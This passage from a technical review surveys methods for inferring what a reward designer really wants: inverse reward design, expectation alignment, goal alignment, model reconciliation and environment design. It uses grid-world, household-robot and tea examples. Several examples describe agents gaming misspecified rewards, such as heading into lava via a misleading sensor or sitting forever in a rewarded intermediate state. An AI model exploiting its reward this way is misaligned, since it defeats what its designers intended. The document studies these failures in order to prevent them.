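In the first, the robot samples a limited number of rewards, plans for each, and adds up the results. The approximation worked better when the sum also included the candidate w itself. Hadfield-Menell (2021) suggests why in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The largest term in a sum of exponentials is often a fair approximation of the whole, and the term for w is the largest because no behaviour scores higher under w than the one produced by planning for w.

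The second approximation replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over routes. This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the probability of a route rises exponentially with its reward. The robot works out how it would drive on the training map under Alice's reward, then infers her goal as if it had watched β demonstrations of that driving. The more the robot trusts Alice, the larger β is.

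### Planning for the worst case

The robot is now uncertain what weight to give lava, but whether this keeps it out of the lava depends on how it plans. Suppose it must choose between a shortcut over two cells of dirt and one of lava, and a detour over six cells of dirt. The average weight on lava across the three candidates is −1, the same as for dirt. A robot that maximises expected reward therefore scores the shortcut at −3 and the detour at −6, and drives into the lava. Averaging over the candidates has the same effect as planning with a single reward, so the robot's uncertainty about lava doesn't affect its choice.

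*Inverse Reward Design* uses risk-averse planning instead. The robot draws a set of rewards from the posterior and picks the route with the highest worst-case score across them. The short cut could be worth as little as −13, while the detour is worth −6 under all three candidate rewards, so the robot takes the detour. If the strange ground had been gold, the robot would have given up a route worth +7. The paper acknowledges that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things along with unfamiliar bad ones.

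Two details of the planning made a large difference in preliminary tests. One was whether the robot looked for the worst reward separately at each step or once for the whole route. Looking at each step was much more robust. The researchers think this is because the robot has only a limited sample of rewards. When it looks at each step, the sample needs to include a reward that scores each type of terrain badly, but these can be different rewards for different types. When it looks once for the whole route, a single reward has to score all of them badly.

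The robot also has to measure all the rewards from a common reference point. Adding ten to every score under one reward doesn't change which route that reward favours, but it can change which reward looks worst. Of the three reference points tested, the average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best, perhaps because the test maps closely resembled the training maps. With this reference point, a robot in doubt tries to do what it would have done in training.

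### Four versions of Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in a grid they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot using their method with one that followed the written reward literally, measuring the share of runs in which each entered lava.

- **Side effects.** The robot can tell all four types of terrain apart, lava included, but the training map has no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect there.
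- **Reward hacking.** The robot has two sensors that always agree in training. At test time, lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other. A literal robot whose reward uses the first sensor may head for the lava, while the cautious robot goes to a target on which both sensors agree.
- **Raw observations.** The robot has no lava detector. It sees each cell as 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain. The researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, with +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
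- **Classifier features.** The numbers are the same, but a classifier first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward applies to the labels.

The published results are a bar chart without printed values. The method cut the number of runs that entered lava in both simpler versions, and it did about as well with raw observations. All the robots did much worse with the classifier. A map has several lava cells, so the classifier has a fair chance of mistaking at least one for a target. The robot also reasons from the classifier's labels, which makes unfamiliar terrain harder to notice.

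These results date from 2017 and come from small simulated grids. The researchers drew the rewards at random for the first two versions and fixed them in advance for the others, rather than having people write them. A conference reviewer of *Inverse Reward Design* asked for a realistic task with a human-written reward. The method also needs the true reward to be among its candidates. For example, if the robot recorded terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants.

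### Getting more evidence from the designer

Later versions use more input from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot multiplies the likelihoods of these rewards to find a goal that explains them all. The researchers tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a person, a vase and a table. On average, people took 51.4% less time than when writing a single reward. Regret in new environments (the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) was 69.8% lower.

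The participants were trying to reproduce a path shown on the screen, so the studies tested how well people can tune a reward once they know what behaviour they want. In further grid experiments, separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types, and made little difference when every map contained all five. The robot planned with the average of the posterior, so it would not have been particularly cautious about terrain missing from every map.

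In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks the designer questions. In one example, Alice wants an assistant that books flights. She adjusts its reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant has never wrongly picked one. Her finished reward shows only which flight she likes best. The assistant therefore asks her to choose between two other rewards, one that would make it book a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it book an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her answer shows how much she minds flying overnight.

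In simulations, even small questions chosen at random led to less regret than the original method after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. The simulated designers made exactly the kind of errors the agent assumed, which favours the method. The method also needs some overnight flights on offer in training. Mindermann and colleagues state that they cannot infer the weight of a feature that is absent from training, and give lava as their example.

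The robot can fill that gap by choosing the environments itself. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had a simulated car propose the traffic scenes it expected to reveal most about the true reward, and asked the designer to revise the reward for each. One was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the current reward led to a crash. With 14 robotics experts as designers, the revised rewards led to fewer faults in new scenes, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards revised on random scenes or the most crowded ones.

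The car can propose only scenes that its simulator can generate. He and Dragan note that their method works best when those scenes cover everything the car will meet after deployment, and that otherwise it remains vulnerable to unanticipated failures. A robot could show Alice lava only if whoever built the simulator had thought of lava, so the method relies on the builder to anticipate what the person writing the reward did not. That can still help, since the builder may know more about the terrain.

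A later forum project, *Risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, builds on both the original method and the version with questions. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that measures uncertainty in reward code written by language models. This measure could identify doubtful code, but it may not reveal that the designer never thought of lava, because the designer's request can still leave no doubt about what code to write.

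### When the training environment is wrong too

Inverse reward design is a form of belief-based inference that treats the training environment M̃ as the designer's model of the world. A robot using true-world inference would instead conclude that Alice had considered lava and was content for the robot to drive through it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that, given what the designer wants, the written reward is independent of the environment. This rules out an engineer who adjusts her reward until the robot behaves well in the environment where it will work.

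But the method covers only some of what a designer can get wrong. It assumes that the robot knows M̃ and that the designer is right about how M̃ works. In practice, M̃ is the environment where the designer tested the robot, which gives the second assumption some support. If Alice wrongly believed that her robot could cross wet grass, she would see it get stuck and change the reward. A designer who writes a reward without watching the result has no such chance to correct it.

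The designer at the two switches rewarded the left switch, wrongly believing that it led to safety. Suppose the robot treats the real panel as the training environment, and the state the designer wants is worth 1 and the other 0. The robot then calculates that a designer who wants the unsafe state is e^β times as likely to have written this reward as one who wants safety. If the robot is 99% sure at first that the designer wants safety, that probability falls to 97% when β is 1 and to 40% when β is 5. A higher β means the robot assumes the designer is better at writing rewards, so it treats the reward as stronger evidence that the designer wants the unsafe state.

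At β = 1 the robot still gets the right answer, because the formula allows for mistakes. But the formula treats mistakes as random, and a false belief produces the same mistake every time. If the designer writes five separate rewards for five such panels, all with the same wrong idea of the wiring, and the robot multiplies the likelihoods as Ratner and colleagues do, the probability it assigns to safety again falls to 40%. After ten, it is below 1%, because the robot counts each repetition of the error as new evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* leaves such systematic errors to future work.

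The natural fix is to treat M̃ as unknown too, as in the first calculation with the switches. The robot would then need evidence about the designer's beliefs, which a list of test maps no longer provides. It could also be wrong about which options the designer considered, the subject of *Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*. It would still be looking for one true reward, although Mechergui and Sreedharan object that there may be no single reward that fits both the designer's model and the true model.

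## Rewards written for the wrong map

Mechergui and Sreedharan propose expectation alignment as an alternative to inverse reward design. The robot uses the designer's model to work out which states the designer expected it to visit or avoid. It then looks for a way to meet those expectations in the true model, rather than for a true reward.

For example, a robot might be in a small flat with six rooms in two rows and a door between each pair of neighbouring rooms.

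| Hall (start) | Corridor | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Dining room | Nursery |

The designer wants the robot to work in the study and keep out of the nursery, where a baby is asleep. The written reward is 1 for every time step the robot spends in the study. It leaves out the nursery, because the designer expects the robot to go straight along the top row. But the designer doesn't know that someone has locked the door between the hall and the corridor.

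The robot now has to go through the kitchen and the dining room, and from there it can reach the study through either the corridor or the nursery. Both routes take four moves, so they earn the same written reward and a literal robot could take either. Although this designer rewarded an outcome rather than a means, the robot may still go through the nursery and wake the baby.

### Expectations as shares of time

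Expectation alignment describes what the designer expects in terms of occupancy frequency, the share of its time that a policy spends in each state, with later steps counting for less:

x(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γᵗ P(the robot is in s at step t)

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the robot takes the route the designer has in mind. It is in the hall at step 0, in the corridor at step 1 and in the study from step 2 onwards. Its occupancies, which add up to 1, are then 0.1 for the hall, 0.09 for the corridor, 0.81 for the study and 0 for every other room.

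An expectation consists of a set of states, a comparison such as > or =, and a number between 0 and 1. The designer of the flat has two:

- ⟨{study}, >, 0⟩: the robot should spend some time in the study.
- ⟨{nursery}, =, 0⟩: the robot should spend no time in the nursery.

A designer who wanted the robot in the study at least half the time would write ⟨{study}, ≥, 0.5⟩ instead. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that this notation can express what people want, not that people keep such numbers in their heads. They also consider why a designer would not hand over the list of expectations itself. In a large environment the list could be very long, while a reward might fit into a few lines of code. The list would also have the same omissions as a reward.

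Three definitions connect expectations to rewards:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the designer thinks the robot might choose under it meets all the expectations in the designer's model.
- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal under it in the true model breaks at least one expectation there.
- A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all the expectations in the true model.

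The reward of a point for being in the study is human-sufficient, because the only sensible route on the designer's map avoids the nursery. It is also misspecified, because one of the two best routes in the real flat goes through the nursery. The other goes through the corridor and is expectation-aligned. An expectation-aligned policy can also score poorly under the written reward, as in the two-switch example, where the robot that ends up safe scores nothing.

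The first definition refers to what the designer thinks the robot might choose, which is separate from the designer's model of the environment. A designer could be right about every door in the flat and still misjudge how the robot will respond to a reward. The framework therefore covers both false beliefs about the world and errors of reasoning, like those Booth and colleagues saw among people writing rewards for the hungry creature.

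### When no reward works in both models

Mechergui and Sreedharan's first theorem is that, for some pairs of models and some expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. They prove it with the two-switch example. The designer expects the robot to reach the safe end state and never the unsafe one, but believes the switches are wired the opposite way from how they are. In the paper, rewards are given for taking an action in a state. The robot cannot act in either end state, so it can earn rewards only for pressing the two switches.

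The designer approves of a reward only if it is at least as high for pressing left as for pressing right. If it is higher for pressing left, the robot also presses left in the true model and ends up in the unsafe state. If the two are equal, a designer who assumed the robot would break the tie by pressing left might still approve. But pressing left is then one of two optimal policies in the true model, and one bad optimal policy is enough to make a reward misspecified.

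Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it makes no sense to speak of one true reward. The written reward produces the right behaviour on the designer's map, and any reward that sent the real robot to safety would look wrong to the designer. The reward does not carry over from one model to the other as the expectations do. In their view, this rules out methods such as inverse reward design.

That conclusion is too broad for the example, because the proof depends on where the robot can collect its points. Mechergui and Sreedharan do not consider a reward that gives the robot a point in the safe end state, for instance for waiting there for one step. That reward leads the robot to safety in both models, and the designer would approve of it. An agent using inverse reward design could even infer this reward from a point for the left press, if the agent used the designer's imagined panel as the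 training environment and included rewards for end states among its candidates.

Attaching rewards to states does not always help. Suppose a robot has to visit two rooms, A and B, and can either stay in the first room it enters or go through a one-way door to the second. The designer thinks the hall leads into A and the door leads from A to B. In fact, the hall leads into B and the door leads from B to A. If the reward depends only on the room, the robot will move on only when the second room gives more reward per step than the first. The designer's model therefore requires a higher reward in B than in A, while the true model requires the opposite. No such reward works in both models, even though the robot could easily visit both rooms in either. This example is not in the paper either, but it supports the paper's theorem without relying on end states where nothing can happen.

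It does not contradict Fu and colleagues' result about rewards that depend only on states. They assume the true reward has that form, and no reward that depends only on the current room can express "visit both".

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already proved something similar in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their proof, an agent moves between two states with two actions. In one environment the first action keeps the agent where it is and the second takes it to the other state; in the other environment the effects are reversed. The task is to take the first action in state 1 and the second action in state 2. An agent that does this settles in state 1 in the first environment, so state 1 must have the higher reward, but it settles in state 2 in the second environment, so state 2 must have the higher reward. Again no reward on states works in both environments, although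 a reward for taking the correct action in each state would.

All three examples therefore have a remedy. Giving a point in the safe end state solves the two-switch problem. Rewarding the actions themselves solves the problem that Abel and colleagues describe. In the two-room example, the designer could reward moving on, or make the reward depend on the robot's history and give 1 for every step after it has visited both rooms. The theorem is true, but it concerns particular kinds of reward and does not indicate how often a designer would find no reward that works in practice.

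A more common difficulty may be that a good reward exists but the designer has no reason to choose it. On a map with the wiring reversed, a point for the left switch and a point for the safe state produce the same behaviour. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a single reward that works in every environment on a list, if one exists. The true wiring would have to be on that list, but a designer who is sure of the wrong wiring would not think to include it.

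People also have reasons to reward means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that this can go badly even when nobody is wrong about the environment. In its example, an agent waits in an ordinary state that gives no reward, passes through an intermediate state where it loses 1 point, reaches a goal worth a large reward and then returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Repeating this circuit earns about 0.19 points per step. Suppose the designer instead gives the intermediate state 1 point because it leads to the goal. The agent can then earn 1 point per step by staying there forever, compared with about 0.21 for repeating the circuit. It never reaches the goal again, and by the designer's real standards it loses a point at every step. The misplaced point was on a state, not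 an action, so what matters is whether the designer rewards the end or a means to it.

### From the written reward to two lists

To turn the framework into an algorithm, Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the robot knows the designer's model and that the designer expects the robot to behave optimally. They also limit expectations to goal states, which the robot must visit at some point, and forbidden states, which it must never visit.

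If the robot treated high-reward states as goals and low-reward states as forbidden, it would learn nothing about the flat's nursery, which has a reward of 0, like the kitchen and the corridor. More generally, a high reward may mark a means rather than a goal, and a missing reward may be an oversight.

Instead, the robot works out every optimal policy for the written reward in the designer's model and looks at which states those policies visit. If even one optimal policy visits a state, the state cannot be forbidden, because the designer would not have approved of a reward that allowed the visit. If even one optimal policy misses a state, the state cannot be a goal. This leaves the robot with two lists:

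- Possibly forbidden: the states that no optimal policy visits.
- Possible goals: the states that every optimal policy visits.

On the designer's map of the flat, every optimal policy takes the robot through the hall and the corridor to the study. Those three rooms are possible goals, and the kitchen, dining room and nursery are possibly forbidden. These two lists contain both of the designer's real expectations and four rooms the designer has no particular view about.

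A large environment has too many policies to check one by one, so the algorithm uses linear programs. A linear program finds the numbers that maximise or minimise a weighted sum while satisfying a set of linear constraints, and standard software solves such problems quickly. Here the numbers are occupancies. Write x(s, a) for the share of time the robot spends taking action a in state s, so that x(s) is the sum over actions. A set of occupancies is possible if it satisfies this equation for every state:

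x(s) = (1 − γ)·[s is the start] + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s)

The dynamics T give the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s. Under the equation, the time spent in a state must equal the time that flows into it. On the designer's route, for example, the flow into the study from the corridor and from staying put is 0.9 × (0.09 + 0.81) = 0.81.

A policy's value is proportional to the sum of each occupancy times its reward, so a first linear program can find the best value in the designer's model. In the flat, this is an average of 0.81 points per step. To test whether a room might be forbidden, a second program finds the policy that spends the most time there while scoring at least 0.81. For the kitchen, that maximum time is zero, so the kitchen might be forbidden. To test whether a room might be a goal, a third program looks for a policy that scores 0.81 and spends no time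 there. No such policy exists for the corridor, so it might be a goal.

### Questions about the rooms in the way

The robot then plans in the true model. Ideally it would visit every possible goal and avoid every possibly forbidden state, and if a policy can do that, it meets the designer's expectations whatever they are. If not, the robot looks for the policy that comes closest, using one more linear program:

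minimise Σ d, with every d at least 0, subject to

x(sᵢ) = dᵢ for each possibly forbidden state sᵢ

x(sⱼ) + dⱼ ≥ ε for each possible goal sⱼ

Each penalty d is positive if the robot enters a possibly forbidden state or misses a possible goal, and ε is a small positive threshold. The published formula has 0 instead of ε, which would have no effect because every policy spends at least zero time in every state.

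In the real flat, with the hall door locked, the robot must go through the kitchen and the dining room, and it incurs a penalty for each. Continuing through the corridor adds no further penalty, while continuing through the nursery adds a third. The program therefore chooses the corridor, and the robot asks about the two penalized rooms on that route, "Do I need to avoid the kitchen?" and "Do I need to avoid the dining room?" The designer answers no to both. The robot takes them off the list, solves the program again, finds a plan without penalties and sets off.

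The robot still doesn't know whether the designer minds it entering the nursery, but it never asks because its plan doesn't go there. If the door from the dining room to the corridor were also locked, the only way to the study would be through the nursery, so the robot would ask about the nursery too. It wouldn't need to ask about the corridor, which it could still visit from the study.

When the designer confirms an expectation, it becomes a fixed constraint. Suppose the designer had ruled out the dining room. The robot could then reach neither the corridor nor the study, so it would ask whether it had to visit them. If the designer said the study was essential, the robot would report that it had no solution. Mechergui and Sreedharan say a robot should either meet the designer's expectations or recognise that it can't. The procedure always ends, since in the worst case the robot asks about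 every state once.

The penalty for a possibly forbidden state grows with the time the robot spends there, so the program does not minimise the number of questions. It may prefer a quick walk through three doubtful rooms to a long stay in one, even though the walk requires three questions.

The two lists also depend on the assumption that the designer expects optimal behaviour. An appendix to the paper relaxes this assumption with the noisy-rational model, the same kind of exponential formula that inverse reward design uses. The robot then considers every policy good enough for the designer to have had in mind. A state is possibly forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and a possible goal if at least one visits it. In the flat, if the designer might have been thinking of a four-move route, the corridor, kitchen, dining room and nursery all go on both lists, and the robot has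 much more to ask about.

### Five kinds of grid

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of simulated grid world. In each, the robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen cells, and the designer's model was a slightly altered copy of the true one. They used four grid sizes for each kind, with five random versions of each size.

They compared the algorithm with two others. Minimax-regret querying, a 2018 method that asks users about possible side effects, did not solve a single problem within the limit of 30 minutes. The other was a simplified form of inverse reward design. It gave a high reward to every state on the list of possible goals and a negative reward to every state on the possibly forbidden list, then planned for that reward without asking anything. These are the averages for the largest grid of each kind:

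| World | What the designer gets wrong | Grid | Questions asked | Seconds taken | Expectations the baseline violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Does not know about a moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Has false information about obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Thinks the robot cannot use some doors | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Misplaces types of terrain | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
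| Maze | Is wrong about which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

On average, the robot asked between 1.4 and 3 questions on the smallest grids and 14.25 in the largest walkway world. Those 14.25 questions cover only about 12% of that world's 121 cells, though a person might still find that many tiresome. The baseline took less than a second on every grid, not counting the time to draw up the two lists.

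Questions and violations are different measures, so the table cannot show that 14.25 questions are worth asking to avoid 3.6 violations. The table has no column for the new algorithm's violations because the paper relies on a guarantee that there are none. The guarantee holds if the robot has the right model of the designer, the designer expects optimal behaviour, and the designer answers correctly. All three conditions were met in the experiments because the robot was given the designer's model, and the same program set the expectations and answered the questions, with no human participants.

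The baseline is also a weak stand-in for inverse reward design. It had no posterior over rewards, so it couldn't plan cautiously, and it used the same two lists as the new algorithm. Since both methods had the same information about the designer, the difference between them comes mostly from one being able to ask questions. A test of belief-based inference would compare two robots that can both ask questions, one using the designer's model and the other using the true model.

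Mechergui and Sreedharan acknowledge that they assume the designer's model is known, and they point to existing methods for learning people's beliefs about dynamics. They also leave out mistakes in writing down the reward, such as bugs in the code.

### Without a single map of the designer's beliefs

Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, a follow-up with Sreedharan, relax the first of these assumptions. Their robot has a set of models that the designer might hold, but doesn't know which one the designer actually holds. In their example, a tourist who doesn't know that the city has a metro asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and walk through the centre. If the tourist was looking forward to the river, they had no reason to mention it, because every route on their map crossed it.

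Tulli and colleagues call a state like the river crossing a bottleneck because every path to the goal passes through it. Their robot finds the bottlenecks in each model the designer might hold and treats all of them as possible subgoals. It then works out which combinations it can achieve in the true model. If it can achieve all of them together, it asks nothing. Otherwise it asks as few questions as possible on average, starting with the bottlenecks it cannot reach at all, which they prove is the best order. The method covers only states that the designer wants the robot to visit, so the robot would not find out about the nursery.

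In simulations on 4 × 4 grids, the robot asked 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. On 8 × 8 grids, it averaged 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6, in three of the four kinds of world. Each average comes from only three runs, and the savings on the 6 × 6 grids may have been due to chance. A program again supplied the answers, and Tulli and colleagues say the next step is to run studies with real users.

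In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested language models on a related problem. They generated 500 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. Each model was given an accurate description of the situation, the designer's mistaken description, the plan the designer expected the robot to follow, and some of the designer's goals. It had to infer the remaining goals. The expected plan is more direct evidence than a reward, because it shows how the designer thinks the task will go.

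With the better of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model tested, found 44% to 75% of the missing goals, depending on the type of task. It named the complete set of goals, with nothing added, in 12% to 52% of cases. No model asked a question unless Sikes and Sreedharan told it to.

Telling the models to ask the designer questions had mixed results. Gemma-4-26B got 42% of the block-stacking tasks completely right, up from 13%, but its other scores hardly changed. Qwen improved at stacking blocks but did worse on the other four types of task, partly because it added goals that the designer did not have. Another language model played the designer. It often answered by listing the goals outright, which should have made the task easy, but it sometimes included false statements. Sikes and Sreedharan tested fairly small open models and left paid ones to later work, so the scores don't show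 what the strongest systems can do.

Another option is to change the environment instead of the robot's plan. *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2026) measures the difference between the state a robot brings about and the state the person expected, and looks for the smallest set of changes to the environment that reduces it. In the flat, unlocking the door between the hall and the corridor would make the designer's map correct, and the reward would then work as written.

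## Requirements the designer never thought to state

The user who doesn't think to mention water when asking for tea may not mention the tea leaves either. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan work out how a robot could recover such requirements. The robot starts from a request and the user's own idea of how to carry it out, whereas expectation alignment starts from a written reward.

### Good leaves and a ladder

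A user asks a household robot for tea and gives it a plan: fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves, and make the tea. The user wrongly assumes that the robot can climb ladders and has overlooked some poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. A robot that takes the request for tea literally uses the poor leaves because they are closest.

In the formal setting, a state is a list of facts that are true, an action adds or removes facts, and a goal is a set of facts that must be true at the end. There are no probabilities or rewards. A stated goal is misaligned with the true goal if the robot has some sequence of actions that achieves everything in the stated goal but not everything in the true one. By this definition, leaving out a requirement is harmless if the real world guarantees it. For example, if the robot had no way to make tea without water, the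 user would lose nothing by not mentioning water.

The robot cannot carry out the user's plan, but it can simulate it. In the true model the plan breaks off at the climb, so a robot that simulated it there would never get to the leaves. In the user's model the plan runs to the end and produces the final state the user expects. Suppose that state contains five facts:

- there is tea
- the tea contains water
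- the tea contains good leaves
- the ladder stands by the cupboard
- the robot has used the ladder

The user believes the plan achieves the true goal, so everything in that goal must be on this list. The user stated the first fact, and the other four are candidates. The robot then proceeds as follows:

1. If it cannot achieve the stated goal, it reports that there is no plan.
2. If it can bring about everything on the list, it does so and asks nothing.
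3. Otherwise, it asks about the candidates one at a time. If the user wants one, the robot adds it to the goal, and gives up if it cannot achieve the enlarged goal.
4. If the user does not need a candidate, the robot drops it. The robot stops asking once it has a plan that achieves the goal so far and all the candidates it has not asked about.

Suppose the robot can carry the ladder and has an arm long enough to reach the good leaves without it. The only fact it cannot bring about is having used the ladder, so it asks the user about that, and the user doesn't mind. The robot then makes good tea, but it also stands the ladder next to the cupboard, where it has no use, to avoid asking the user another question.

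To choose the order of its questions, the robot estimates how likely each fact f is to be part of the true goal:

p(f) ∝ exp(−β |C − C_f|)

Here C is the number of steps in the user's plan, and C_f is the number in the shortest plan, in the user's model, that achieves both the stated goal and f. The parameter β sets how closely people are assumed to stick to the shortest plan. Extra steps suggest that the user wanted something besides the stated goal. Suppose the user knew about the poor leaves and merely forgot to mention quality, a possibility Mechergui and Sreedharan also allow. Making tea would then take two steps, but the user's plan takes five. Making tea with good leaves takes at least five steps, so with β at 1, wanting good leaves gets a weight of 1. Making tea and having the ladder by the cupboard takes at least four, so wanting the ladder there gets 0.37. Making tea and having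 water takes only two, so wanting water gets 0.05.

But if the user has overlooked the poor leaves, the shortest way to get any tea in the user's model takes five steps, so every fact on the list gets the same weight. The formula can pick out a requirement the user forgot, but not one the user took for granted. The procedure can still handle both, because the weights affect only the order of the questions and the robot never drops a fact without asking.

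Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that deciding whether the robot can reach the true goal with a given number of questions is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. For the proof, they take any ordinary planning problem and imagine a user who believes that one magic action solves it. The user's plan is that action alone, and the robot may ask about every fact. The robot then succeeds exactly when the original problem has a solution. The difficulty in this proof comes entirely from planning, so the theorem doesn't show that working out what the user wants makes the problem any harder.

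They tested the procedure on 25 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They deleted one fact from each goal and created the user's model by randomly removing some conditions and side effects of actions. In 13 problems the robot asked nothing, because it could bring about everything the user expected. In the eight block-stacking and logistics problems where it did ask, its questions covered 82% to 95% of the candidates on average. In the other four problems they covered 28% to 61%. Most of the saving therefore came from checking whether any question was necessary, rather than from choosing good questions.

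In the tea example, the robot asked an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs, and once needed eight. It would have needed only one if it had asked about the ladder first, since either answer settles the matter. A robot that asked about eight facts in random order until it reached the ladder would average 4.5 questions. The experiments also provide little evidence about why people leave things out, because Mechergui and Sreedharan chose the missing facts at random, without regard to the user's false beliefs.

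### Three responses to a mistaken user

Goal alignment grew out of human-aware planning, in which a robot plans using both its own model of the task and a person's beliefs about the robot. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes how a robot can either conform to people's expectations or change them.

Explicable planning is the first option. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and if it has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may cost it the least effort. To avoid such surprises, the robot chooses the plan π that minimises

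cost(π) + α · dist(π, π′)

where π′ is the plan the person expects, dist measures how different the two plans are, and α sets how much the difference matters. Since people's expectations are hard to observe, Zhang and colleagues have the robot learn a substitute. People watch examples of its behaviour and label each action with the task it seems to serve. The robot then predicts the labels for a new plan and counts how many actions would make sense to an observer.

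The second option is model reconciliation, in which the robot keeps its plan and corrects the person's model until the plan makes sense in that model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a real robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the body. Someone who doesn't know any of this sees the tuck as a pointless step. The robot could explain all three differences between the two models, but it only needs to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm. With that one correction, the robot's plan becomes the best plan in the person's model too.

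The shortest explanation may stop working when the person learns more about the robot's model. If they later learn that Fetch must also crouch, but not that tucking the arm makes it crouch, the plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that still works whatever else the person learns about the model. In their block-stacking and rover tests, the shortest explanations contained one to three of the ten differences between the models. For one block-stacking problem, finding the shortest explanation took 18 seconds with three differences between the models and nearly two hours with ten.

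Neither explicable planning nor model reconciliation is sure to produce good tea. Explicable planning usually takes the goal as given, and here the stated goal is only tea. The robot might carry the ladder to the cupboard, set it up, and then take the poor leaves from the bottom, which looks much like the user's plan but makes bad tea. With model reconciliation, the robot would make tea from the poor leaves and explain that there are leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. Its plan is then the shortest one in the user's corrected model, so it doesn't have to mention that it can't climb. The explanation is true and at least lets the user object to the leaves, but the robot treats the mismatch as something to explain rather than as evidence about the goal.

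Mechergui and Sreedharan describe goal alignment as inverting this process. The robot uses the difference between the two models to reconstruct the outcome the user expected, then achieves it by whatever means it has. The user may be surprised to see an arm reach past the ladder, but they get the right tea. This assumes that the user cares only about the final outcome, as Mechergui and Sreedharan state in an earlier version of the paper from 2023. A user who cares how the robot behaves along the way can still fit the framework if the final state includes a record of that behavior, such as the fact that the robot used the ladder.

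Environment design means changing the robot's surroundings before it acts, which in the kitchen example would mean throwing out the poor leaves. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an imagined greenhouse where someone asks a robot to water the plants and expects it to use a watering pail. The robot uses a hose, splashes the hot lamps and starts a fire. Removing the hose beforehand would have prevented the fire without anyone having to ask a question. However, the robot's designers would have to know about the danger in advance, and other people might need the hose.

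All these methods need some information about what the person believes. *Goal Alignment* assumes that the robot has the user's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, because describing everything they believe is cumbersome for people. Its system uses a language model to guess from the person's question where the person and the robot differ. In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot instead learns about the person's model by offering an explanation and seeing how the person responds.

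### The museum and the metro

Tulli and colleagues imagine a tourist who has never heard of the metro and asks a robot for a route to the art museum without supplying a plan. The robot has only a set of models the tourist might hold. Every route on the tourist's map crosses the river, so the tourist will make the same request whether they look forward to the river or don't care about it. The robot therefore has to find the bottlenecks, the places that every route on the map passes through, because any of them might matter to the tourist.

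To test whether a bridge is a bottleneck, the robot assigns a small hypothetical reward to reaching the museum and a much larger penalty to crossing the bridge. It then computes the best policy in the tourist's model. If that policy earns more than zero, there is a way around the bridge; otherwise, the bridge is a bottleneck.

The robot might have to consider infinitely many models, since the tourist could hold any belief about how likely each action is to succeed. Tulli and colleagues replace each uncertain action with a set of deterministic actions, one for each possible result. This keeps every path that had some chance of reaching the museum and adds no new ones, so the bottlenecks stay the same. With a finite number of states, there are only finitely many of these simplified models, so the robot can test them all and collect every bottleneck it finds.

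It then looks for the largest combinations of bottlenecks that it can visit on the way to the museum in the true model. To check a combination, it adds a record of the bottlenecks already visited to each state and rewards reaching the museum only if the record is complete. For k bottlenecks, this multiplies the number of states by 2ᵏ. The search saves some work by skipping any combination that contains a smaller one it has already found to be impossible.

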